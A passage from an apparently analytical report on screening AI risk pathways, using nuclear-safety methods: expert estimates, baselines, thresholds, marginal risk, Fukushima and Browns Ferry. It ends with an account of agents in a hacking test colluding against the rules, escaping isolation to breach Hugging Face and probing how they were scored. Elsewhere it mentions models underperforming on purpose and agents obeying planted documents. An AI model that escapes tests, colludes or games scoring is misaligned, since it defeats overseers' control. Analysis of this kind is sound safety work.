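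The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. The human estimates also had such a long upper tail that the mean was above the 75th percentile. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a company that wants a cautious figure shouldn't use simulated experts alone, since their errors here were probably on the low side.

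In the simulated experts' estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios but reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The reductions arose partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. But they had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean. An estimate can therefore fall because someone left out the bad cases, even if their view of the most likely outcome hasn't changed.

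Human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the level without AI, apparently having overlooked that level. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Reviewers can catch such errors if they look for them. In the methodology paper, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data, but it takes little effort, and a company could use it to find out whether its own reviewers read the numbers before approving them.

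#### Why these figures are not bounds

Some of the team's assumptions are pessimistic. It assumed that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Other assumptions make the result too low:

- An attack counts only if every step succeeds, although thieves who steal the data and fail to encrypt it still do damage.
- Analysts normally add a small "leak" probability for routes to the harm that they haven't modelled. The team set it to zero for simplicity.
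- The number of attackers doesn't depend on how well attacks work, although a more profitable crime would presumably attract more criminals.
- The experts gave ranges for the average damage, which leaves out much of the risk from a rare, enormous attack.

These errors don't cancel in any known way, so the 95th percentile, $1.75 billion, isn't a reliable upper limit. A bounding estimate needs every important assumption to err on the high side, or at least a margin large enough to cover those that don't.

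Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Screening is partly a matter of setting priorities, so the results could help there too. However, a ranking is only fair if the same kind of expert estimated every entry, because the human and simulated estimates were far apart. The nine scenarios also can't serve as a total for calculating a pathway's share of cyber risk, because the team had to describe each one so narrowly to estimate it that together they cover an unknown part of that risk.

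If a company has thirty or forty pathways, doing a full study of this kind for each would defeat the purpose of screening. The company could start with bounds that one analyst can write down in an hour, and use expert panels only where a bound is close to the threshold. If even that isn't feasible, broad bands like those of Wisakanto and colleagues can at least separate very small contributions from the rest.

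### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation may show that a pathway contributes only one in a billion per year. The calculation could also be wrong, because of a slip in the arithmetic, a missing route or a false belief about the system. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that this possibility limits how low an estimate can credibly go. Their main example was the argument that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. In symbols,

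P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument gives 10⁻⁹ per year, it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10⁻³ per year if it were. Then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The result is a thousand times higher than the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the analyst spent another year lowering the calculated figure to 10⁻¹², the total would hardly change, so that time would be better spent looking for flaws.

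One in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument about a new AI system is flawed. Even for meteorites, where the physics is well understood, the Belgian and Westinghouse estimates differed by a factor of more than seventy because they used different methods. For AI, the most likely flaw is that testers underestimated what the model can do, either because they didn't get its best performance or because it underperformed on purpose. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other input if they added it to their models, because it would mean all their risk estimates were too low at once.

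The company can apply the formula to the hidden-instructions pathway, whose final bound of 0.001 depended on a test in which the agent obeyed none of 300 planted documents. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test was misleading, and that the agent would then obey one document in ten. The bound in that case is 0.01, and the overall figure is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0015, which is still below the threshold of 0.004. But if a misleading test could mean that the agent obeys every time, the bound in that case is 0.1, the overall figure is about 0.006, and the company has to keep the pathway. The decision therefore depends less on the test result than on how often the agent could obey if the test was misleading.

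Screening is still possible even though no argument is certain. Not every pathway ends up with a floor of one in a million or worse, because the floor also depends on the risk that remains if the argument for ignoring the pathway fails. A war started by an offensive email is extremely unlikely even if the argument for ignoring it is flawed. But if an argument that a model can't help build a biological weapon fails, the model might be quite dangerous.

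A simple argument such as "the agent has no network connection" has fewer possible errors than a forty-step calculation and is easier to check. A second argument also helps if it rests on different facts. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, which would lower the floor in the example to about 10⁻⁹.

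### Whether expert opinion can screen anything out

For many AI pathways, the only available estimates are expert opinions. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the obstacles to modeling AI risk. An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, which nobody can check for catastrophes that haven't happened.

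The largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), shows the problem. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, over three rounds, 272 experts rated how likely each of 24 areas of AI risk was to cause, within five years, catastrophic harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

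Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10%. The average was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). When the experts assumed that people would take practical steps to reduce the risks, the average was still above 5% for all 24.

A probability of 5% over five years is about 1% per year, or ten thousand times a threshold of one in a million. An absolute threshold like those used for reactors wouldn't remove any item from this list. A relative threshold wouldn't help much more, because the figures are close together. In the business-as-usual results, the 95% confidence interval for the concentration of power is about 12% to 25%, which includes the average for every other risk in the top five.

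The numbers are more reasonable than they may look, because a loss of $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, and a widespread technology could plausibly cause it through many small harms over five years. Saeri and colleagues say that the values summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

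The figures may still be too high for screening. They are averages, which a minority can raise. If 80% of a panel says 1% and the other 20% says 25%, the average is 5.8%, although most of the panel thinks the risk is far below 5%. The severity scale also had five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who had no idea and divided their probability evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest averages in the survey. The 24 risks also overlap. Help with making a biological weapon, for example, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were separate and independent, with at least 5% each, the chance of one or more catastrophes in five years would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, even after the practical steps. Most of the panel probably doesn't believe this.

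The main difficulty is that an area such as "false or misleading information" has no stated steps, so each expert has to imagine a pathway, and two experts who give the same number may have different events in mind. People can judge a narrow question much better, such as how often a permission check would block a certain command, and someone can later compare the answer with the logs. But experts who only answer about listed steps can't warn about a route that the analyst left out. A company should therefore also ask its experts to estimate the total for the area, and look for a missing pathway if that estimate is much higher than the sum of the parts.

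Experts' probability estimates are a safer basis for keeping a pathway than for dropping one. If experts think an area is dangerous, that is a good reason to list its pathways carefully, even if their percentages are unreliable. But if they give a pathway a tiny probability without other evidence, the estimate reflects only their confidence, and the chance that they are mistaken is probably larger than the estimate. Dropping the pathway requires evidence that at least one of its steps is unlikely, such as a test showing that the agent's login can't reach the database.

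## Screening when the baseline risk is poorly known

An analyst who wants to drop every pathway whose risk is below 1% of the baseline has to know the baseline first. For the most severe harms, there is rarely a record from which to estimate it. Published estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war, for example, can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### A false alarm in nuclear early warning

Nuclear command is a good test case because the risk of nuclear war existed long before modern AI, and nobody knows how large it is. The American command system has over 200 components. According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, simpler forms of AI already help with tasks such as early warning, and AI may later advise decision-makers.

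The risk depends heavily on the task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who sorted the possible uses of AI into eight kinds. They thought AI might be less risky in weapons research but saw extreme risks in using it to support decisions. They also said some uses could reduce the danger, for example by improving the analysis of surveillance data.

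Early-warning systems gave false alarms long before anyone added AI to them. In 1960, American systems reported with "99.9% certainty" that Russian missiles were on their way. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* recounts that the cause was the rising moon. An AI system that combines sensor data could make a similar mistake. Suppose it reports a non-existent attack once in ten years. Other sensors fail to correct the report one time in a hundred, the operators pass it on one time in ten, and the country's leaders then order a launch one time in ten. The contribution is

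0.1 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁵ accidental launches per year.

These inputs are invented, but the steps resemble an event tree that *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) suggests for false threat data. An accidental launch might not start a war, but the calculations below assume that it would, so that the pathway and baseline estimates cover the same harm.

### Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war

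The American government publicly estimated the risk of nuclear war at 10% a year at the start of the Cold War, between 0.5% and 2% in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1% in the 1980s. Hellman, a Stanford engineer, thinks 10% a year is almost surely too high. At that rate, the chance of getting through 70 years without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 1,600.

Hellman has also built an estimate from its parts, using only crises that involve Cuba. He put the rate of events that could start such a crisis at 6% a year, the chance that one becomes a major crisis at a third, and the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%. Multiplying these gives between 0.2% and 1% a year. The last factor is the hardest to estimate, because no crisis between nuclear powers has led to the use of a nuclear weapon.

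A 2013 model by Anthony Barrett and others estimated the annual probability of only inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Its median was about 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) described 14 interrelated scenarios that might cover every way a nuclear war could begin. They didn't give a probability because they thought this would take more analysis than would fit in one paper.

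Part of the spread in baseline estimates comes from different definitions. One estimate of about 0.1% a year counts only wars with at least 100 nuclear detonations, which leaves out a single accidental strike. An analyst has to choose a baseline that covers the same event as the pathway estimate, or the pathway's share of the baseline risk will be meaningless.

Hellman argues that even an estimate accurate to only one or two orders of magnitude is useful. If the probability of nuclear deterrence failing were 1 in 100 million per year, the risk would be acceptable. At 1% per year, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war. A very rough estimate is enough to distinguish these cases. Screening by share usually needs more precision, because a tenfold error in the baseline causes a tenfold error in the share.

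### Which share to use

Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² per year. Most of the estimates above are in the upper part of this range or higher. The false-alarm pathway contributes 10⁻⁵ per year, which is 10% of the lowest baseline in the range and 0.1% of the highest. With a threshold of 1% of the baseline, the company that builds the system would keep the pathway in the first case and drop it in the second.

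The analyst could describe the uncertainty with a *log-uniform* distribution, which makes a baseline between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ as likely as one between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². If a is the bottom of the range, b the top and c the contribution, then

- the chance that the share exceeds 1% is 50%, because this happens whenever the baseline is below 10⁻³;
- the average share is c × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a), or about 2.1%;
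- the average baseline is (b − a) / ln(b/a), or about 0.00215 per year, and the pathway's share of it is about 0.5%.

The average share is above the threshold, but the share of the average baseline is below it, although both come from the same assumptions. They differ because low baselines have the most influence on the average share, while high baselines have the most influence on the share of the average baseline. About half of the average baseline comes from the 15% of the probability distribution where nuclear war is most likely.

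The 0.5% is the pathway's share of the expected harm. The baseline, averaged over its whole range, implies about 215 wars in 100,000 years, and the pathway adds one. A government dividing a budget among all the causes of nuclear war should compare them by this share.

The 2.1% is harder to defend. It is an average of percentages of different totals, so it doesn't correspond to any amount of harm, and one unlikely value can dominate it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 99% chance that the baseline is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million a year. The average share would be about 10%, although the actual share is almost certainly 0.1%.

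The company should decide whether to drop the pathway using the 50% chance that it exceeds the 1% threshold, because the company chose that threshold thinking that pathways above it deserve a study. By the earlier cost test, it should keep the pathway unless the study would cost more than half of what it stands to lose by missing a serious one. No study would cost that much if the possible loss is a nuclear war, so the company should keep this pathway.

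### Rules that work with an uncertain baseline

The company can turn each way of handling the baseline into a rule, then calculate the largest contribution it could drop under that rule. The last column shows the result if a pessimistic expert persuades the company to raise the top of the range from 1% to 10% a year.

| Rule for dropping a pathway | Limit if the baseline is 0.01% to 1% | Limit if the baseline is 0.01% to 10% |
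|---|---|---|
| Below 1% of the average baseline | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| At most a 50% chance that the share exceeds 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average share below 1% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| At most a 10% chance that the share exceeds 1% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Below 1% of the lowest baseline | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Under the first rule, the pessimist's estimate lets the company ignore pathways almost seven times as large, even though nobody has learned anything reassuring about them. The rule based on the lowest baseline avoids this problem, but a single optimist who puts the risk of war at one in a million per year would reduce the limit to 10⁻⁸, and the company could ignore hardly any pathways. The company should therefore use the low end of a range with a stated confidence, such as the 5th percentile, rather than the most optimistic estimate it can find.

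A limit on the chance of exceeding the share is less sensitive to one extreme opinion than using the lowest baseline. But it requires a full probability distribution, and the log-uniform one is only an assumption. The company also has to choose the permitted chance. The cost test gives a natural value, the cost of the study divided by the possible loss, which was 1% in the earlier example. As the possible loss grows, this value shrinks towards zero and the rule becomes almost the same as using the lowest baseline, so for catastrophic harms the company might as well use the lowest baseline, which is simpler.

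*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trigger of this kind for biological weapons. Analysts would simulate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. The trigger would apply if the increase exceeded a preset ratio, such as a doubling, in at least 10% of the simulated scenarios. Most of the increase would also have to come at the steps that are now hardest for attackers, such as obtaining materials. The paper offers this as a target for future work because nobody has yet published the estimates the trigger requires.

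Another remedy is to rank the pathways by their contribution to risk instead of calculating each one's share of the baseline. Dividing every contribution by the same baseline doesn't change their order, so the company can study the largest first without knowing the baseline. It also needs a rule for when to stop, which doesn't require the baseline either. It could stop when another study wouldn't prevent enough harm to justify its cost, or when the combined risk of the remaining pathways fits within its allowance for discarded risk, which is a share of the deployment's own total.

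Ranking fails if the analyst estimated the contributions from different baselines. Suppose one pathway increases the yearly damage from cybercrime by 0.1%, and another causes $300 million of damage regardless of how much cybercrime costs. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the first pathway adds $100 million and ranks second. If it costs $1 trillion, the first pathway adds $1 billion and ranks first.

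### Whether an absolute threshold avoids the problem

With an absolute threshold, the decision no longer seems to depend on the baseline. Saltini and Pan suggest that governments agree to keep the risk of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year. They take their method from civil nuclear regulation, where by 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark of one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Countries could use any mixture of AI and other systems if they could show that the total risk of accidental launch from all initiating events stayed below the limit.

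The false-alarm pathway, at 10⁻⁵ per year, is a hundred times this limit. Yet if the baseline is 1% a year, a rule that drops every pathway below 1% of the baseline would discard anything under 10⁻⁴ per year, including this one. A percentage cutoff that looks sensible could therefore exclude a pathway with almost a thousand times the risk that Saltini and Pan would permit from all causes together.

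Saltini and Pan propose the limit of 10⁻⁷ per year mainly as an alternative to promises that a human will always make the launch decision. They rightly argue that such a promise doesn't limit the risk, because the human may trust a false report. But the limit is extremely hard to verify. Experience alone would take about 30 million years without an accident to support it with 95% confidence. An event tree can produce a small number sooner, but only if the safeguards fail independently. If the other sensors send their data through the same AI model, the chance that they fail to correct a false report might be one in two rather than one in a hundred, which would make the contribution to the risk fifty times as high.

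Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying is still worthwhile, because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees.

An absolute threshold also fails to escape the baseline when the contribution itself depends on it. Anterola and colleagues show this for cybercrime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, they assume that AI adds some percentage to the number of attempts. For phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), the calculation is

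0.20 × 80 million attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 ≈ $19 billion a year.

The 80 million is the number of attempts without AI, 0.20 is the increase, 0.12 is the chance that an added attempt succeeds, and $10,000 is the loss from each success. If cybercrime is really twice as large as they think, the harm that AI adds doubles too. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the yearly totals are:

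| Who can use the model | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion | 27% |
| Anyone can use it online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion | 14% |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion | 0.06% |

The paper compares these totals with a limit of $1 billion a year. The amount comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, so the comparison is rough. Open online access exceeds the limit at every baseline. Access for vetted customers stays below it at every baseline, though by less than a factor of two at the highest. The baseline matters for pathways in between. One that adds 0.2% to cybercrime would cause $0.2 billion of harm at the lowest baseline and $2 billion at the highest,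 so the analyst couldn't say whether it exceeded the limit.

The cautious choice of baseline differs between the two examples. For the false alarm, the analyst calculated the contribution from the steps of the pathway but didn't know its share of the baseline. When the contribution is fixed in this way and the threshold is relative, the analyst should use the low end of the baseline. For cybercrime, the analyst has assumed the share but doesn't know the contribution in dollars. When the contribution grows with the baseline and the threshold is absolute, the analyst should use the high end.

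How the baseline is defined can matter as much as how uncertain it is. Americans reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024. A pathway that adds $1 billion is 6% of that figure but only 0.2% of the $500 billion estimate, which covers the whole world and includes unreported losses and spending on defence. Whether the pathway exceeds a 1% threshold therefore depends on which of these two respectable sources the analyst uses.

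The division into ten types of attack is also weak evidence for screening, so a small share in such a table is not a reason to drop a type. Anterola and colleagues chose inputs that make the types add up to $500 billion, which means that raising the figure for one type would require lowering another. They describe the inputs as illustrative and the large share of simple, high-volume attacks as a modelling choice.

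### Harms with almost no baseline

For some harms the baseline is close to zero. Anterola and colleagues had planned to apply the same method to sophisticated biological attacks as to cybercrime, but such attacks are so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how often they happen, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Murray and colleagues note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no non-AI baseline.

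A pathway's risk cannot be expressed as a share of a baseline risk of zero, and if the baseline is almost zero, every pathway's share looks enormous. In one sense this is safe, because the analyst keeps every pathway for detailed assessment. But the relative threshold then saves no work, and an analyst under pressure to reduce the workload may look for a larger risk to use as the reference.

If a developer uses expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk as the baseline, screening could exclude dangerous pathways. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the average estimates for individual areas of risk ranged from at least 5% over five years, if people take practical steps to reduce the risks, to 21.5% if they don't. With a baseline of roughly 1% to 5% a year and a threshold of 1% of that baseline, the developer could drop a pathway that contributes as much as 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. If the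 harm were a million deaths, even the lower cutoff would allow 100 expected deaths a year from a single pathway that nobody had studied.

These estimates are also unsuitable as a baseline because they cover the risk from AI as a whole, including the deployment under assessment. If a developer's own products become more alarming, experts will raise their estimates, and the developer can then leave more pathways out of the detailed assessment. For harms with no usable baseline, an absolute threshold or a severity override is safer than a threshold set as a percentage of expert estimates.

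### How a relative threshold lets risk grow

Even a perfectly measured baseline can mislead analysts. Suppose relations between the nuclear powers worsen and the yearly risk of war rises from 0.1% to 1%. Under a 1% rule, the limit for dropping a pathway rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, so the company studies less of its early-warning system even though war has become more likely.

If other causes of war now pose more risk, a government that can move staff between problems has good reason to shift effort to them. The company can't do anything about causes such as a border dispute, so the time it saves by dropping a pathway won't reduce the larger risk.

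Tension also makes the pathway itself more dangerous, because leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. If the chance that they order a launch rises from one in ten to one in two, the pathway's contribution rises fivefold, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Its share of the baseline still falls from 1% to 0.5%, because the baseline rises tenfold.

Another problem arises when the baseline includes earlier AI systems. Suppose developers release 100 models one after another, and each adds 1% to the risk that exists when it comes out. The risk grows to about 2.7 times its original level (1.01¹⁰⁰), even though no single release looks important. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline is a "slippery slope" that could easily lead to exponential growth in the risk from AI.

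*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute risk rises undetected. The paper found that developers use many baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The last two change whenever a developer releases a new model.

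A fixed baseline slows the growth in risk but doesn't stop it. If each of the 100 models adds 1% of the original risk, the total still doubles. Developers therefore also need a limit on the total increase since the fixed date, much as a company needs an allowance for discarded risk. No single developer can enforce this limit on its competitors, so a regulator would have to impose it or companies would have to agree to it.

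Some developers and researchers use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a world with no significant use of AI. A fixed baseline becomes harder to estimate every year, because attackers and defenders keep changing and testers can't fully reproduce 2021 conditions for a control group. The analyst therefore has to imagine part of the world the model is compared with. A fixed baseline is still better than one that rises as AI adds risk, because a rising baseline hides the added risk.

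Anterola and colleagues face the same problem with AI that speeds up AI research. They propose a threshold of progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months, and they insist on fitting that trend to a set period. If the pace doubled every year, the ratio of each year's pace to the previous year's would always be two, while the ratio to a fixed first year would reach eight after three years.

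The test was applied to Claude Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, so the model didn't cross the threshold of about five times the trend. If analysts now adopted 44 as the trend, progress would have to reach about 218 points a year, instead of 82, for a future model to cross the threshold.

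### The case for and against marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the increase in risk that a release causes, compared with a chosen baseline. Many AI developers now rely on this measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives a good reason to use it for models that anyone can download. If such a model only repeats what cheap and accessible tools can already do, it adds very little risk, and a long study of it would waste effort. Marginal risk also separates what a developer can change from what would have happened anyway.

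Researchers can sometimes measure the baseline risk directly. In a trial by the research organisation RAND, some participants planned a biological attack using only the internet, while others also had the language models of the time. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable. Without the internet-only group, the researchers couldn't have told how much of a plan's quality came from the model. However, the trial measured only the quality of plans and didn't estimate the rate of real attacks.

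Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk to total risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they want developers to state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. Officials sometimes think about nuclear risk in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, on the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the US supplied Ukraine with long-range weapons. He considered a rise from 5% to 15% extremely serious. A rise from 5 in a billion to 15 in a billion is also threefold, but it would hardly have influenced the decision about supplying the weapons.

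The main objection is that each developer can use the others' models to justify releasing its own. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI and 5% of the time with either of two equally capable models. Once one model is released, releasing the second doesn't raise the success rate further. Each developer can therefore claim a marginal risk of zero if it expects the other to go ahead, although together they raise the rate by four percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers could end up behaving recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. To avoid this, an assessor can compare the success rate with both models to the rate with neither, and treat the four-point increase as something both developers have to account for.

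European transport regulators have a similar-sounding rule, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing ones. The rule works better for trains than for AI models because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk doesn't rise. A new AI model often runs alongside earlier ones, and people keep copies of any model they can download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes models that people use through a developer's servers, which the developer can withdraw, from models that people have downloaded, which it can't effectively withdraw. Comparing a downloadable model with the previous downloadable model is therefore especially risky.

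A marginal risk that is small at release may grow later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points to DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable model with stronger reasoning. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can bypass the model's safeguards, and further training can weaken those safeguards. The framework also finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so some claims of low marginal risk are based on little measurement.

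Analysts also have to decide whether to subtract the benefits. An early-warning system might prevent more false alarms than it causes, which could lower the overall risk of war. The estimates for Claude Mythos Preview leave out defensive uses of AI, and Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive uses cancelled 75% of the added harm from simple attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Net risk is the right measure for deciding whether to deploy a system, but for screening, analysts should use the risk each pathway adds before benefits are subtracted, because a study might find a way to prevent the new false alarms and keep the benefit.

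Marginal risk is a sound measure if the developer keeps the baseline fixed, states the increase in absolute terms and adds it to the increases from other releases. A small marginal risk is a poor reason to drop a pathway when the baseline is a competitor's latest model.

### Using both thresholds together

The two thresholds fail in different circumstances, so a company can require a pathway to be below both before dropping it, much as the European project ASAMPSA_E does for reactors. The absolute threshold keeps the company from ignoring large risks when the baseline is high, and the relative threshold catches pathways that are small in absolute terms but would still add substantially to the total risk when the baseline is low. The company should test the relative threshold at the low end of the baseline range, so that a pessimistic baseline estimate doesn't lead it to study fewer pathways.

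For the early-warning system, the relative limit would be 1% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per year. If the company accepted Saltini and Pan's limit of 10⁻⁷ for all causes together and wanted to be able to drop ten pathways, it would need a stricter, absolute threshold of 10⁻⁸ for each pathway. The false-alarm pathway far exceeds both.

An estimate as low as 10⁻⁸ isn't credible for a new AI system, because the argument behind it is much more likely than that to be wrong. Whatever the estimate, a severity override would keep any pathway to nuclear war on the list for detailed assessment, unless the company had a plain reason to drop it. For example, an AI tool that schedules lorry maintenance can't cause a launch if it has no connection to the warning network, which an engineer can check.

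Assessors can still rank the remaining pathways by how much risk each contributes. A false-alarm pathway that contributes 10⁻⁵ per year should be studied before a pathway that contributes 10⁻⁷, however likely nuclear war is without AI.

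## How screening goes wrong and when to repeat it

Even a careful screening can drop a pathway that later causes an accident. Two nuclear accidents and several AI incidents in 2026 show where mistakes tend to happen, although in most of these cases nobody seems to have done a formal screening.

### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

In the 1960s, engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that had reached a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later raised the figure to 5.7 and then 6.1 metres. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres struck the site, where the ground around four of the six reactors was 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled most of the backup power, and three reactor cores melted.

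TEPCO had known of evidence for a much larger wave. In 2002, a government earthquake committee warned that a magnitude-8 earthquake of a kind that causes large tsunamis could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. Geologists had also found sand north of the plant that a tsunami in 869 had carried kilometres inland. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers modelled the committee's earthquake and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked a society of civil engineers to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO told the regulator about its 15.7-metre estimate four days before the tsunami.

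A rough calculation would have justified keeping the hazard on a list. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 2 × 10⁻³ a year. If only one in a hundred such earthquakes damaged a core, the hazard would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, twenty times the American screening threshold. An analyst who gave the committee only a 10% chance of being right would still have got 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, twice the threshold.

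Nobody appears to have screened the tsunami in this way. TEPCO's risk assessments mainly covered failures that start inside the plant, and it treated the tsunami as a design question, with one height the plant had to withstand. An estimate of the risk above that height was missing. The tsunami was a cliff-edge hazard because water at ground level could cut off all power, which the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006.

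Japanese courts disagreed about whether the 2002 warning was reliable enough to oblige managers to act. A criminal court acquitted three former executives in 2019, a civil court held former executives liable in 2022, and a higher court reversed the civil ruling in 2025. But an analyst needs much less certainty than a judge, so even doubtful evidence of a severe hazard is a good reason to study the hazard. TEPCO could have protected its backup power during the study.

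Regulators then ordered plants to reassess their hazards. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told every American plant to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards with current data and methods. European operators had to carry out "stress tests" to show how far conditions could exceed a plant's design basis before the plant failed. Japan created a new regulator and made every reactor pass a fresh review before restarting.

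An American task force also wanted plants to repeat the earthquake and flood reviews every ten years. The commission instead chose a continuous process, in which its staff collect new information and reassess a hazard if they find something significant. This saves work, but it depends on someone judging each new finding promptly, which did not happen at TEPCO, where engineers had a new finding for almost three years.

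### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around cables and set fire to the foam seal. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables, and disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept the core covered with water from a pump that normally served another purpose. Two days earlier, a candle had started a similar small fire, which workers had put out and recorded in a log.

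Analysts were finishing the Reactor Safety Study at the time, and their 1974 draft had paid little attention to fire. For the final version, they analyzed the Browns Ferry fire and concluded that fire was about 20% as likely to melt a core as all other causes together.

Later studies attributed a larger share of core damage frequency (CDF) to fire at some plants. NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of five plants, estimated a CDF from fire of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year at Peach Bottom, whose reactors resemble those at Browns Ferry. That was more than four times the CDF from internal events. At Surry, another of the five, fire contributed only about a quarter as much as internal events. For the newer AP1000, fire accounts for about a third of the total CDF.

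Analysts can underestimate a fire if they consider only what it burns directly. The cooling systems at Browns Ferry had separate pumps and pipes, but their cables ran close together, so a single fire could disable several systems. The mistake was to assume that the systems would fail independently. The record doesn't show that anyone applied a criterion and judged fire negligible, so the draft may have left it out for lack of time or methods.

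### AI agents that got out of their tests

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it considered isolated, with fewer safeguards than its products have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages when they should have worked separately, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

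There had been warnings for two months:

- On 8 May, during training, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through a shared software store.
- By 26 May, agents had succeeded, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run didn't need to stop.
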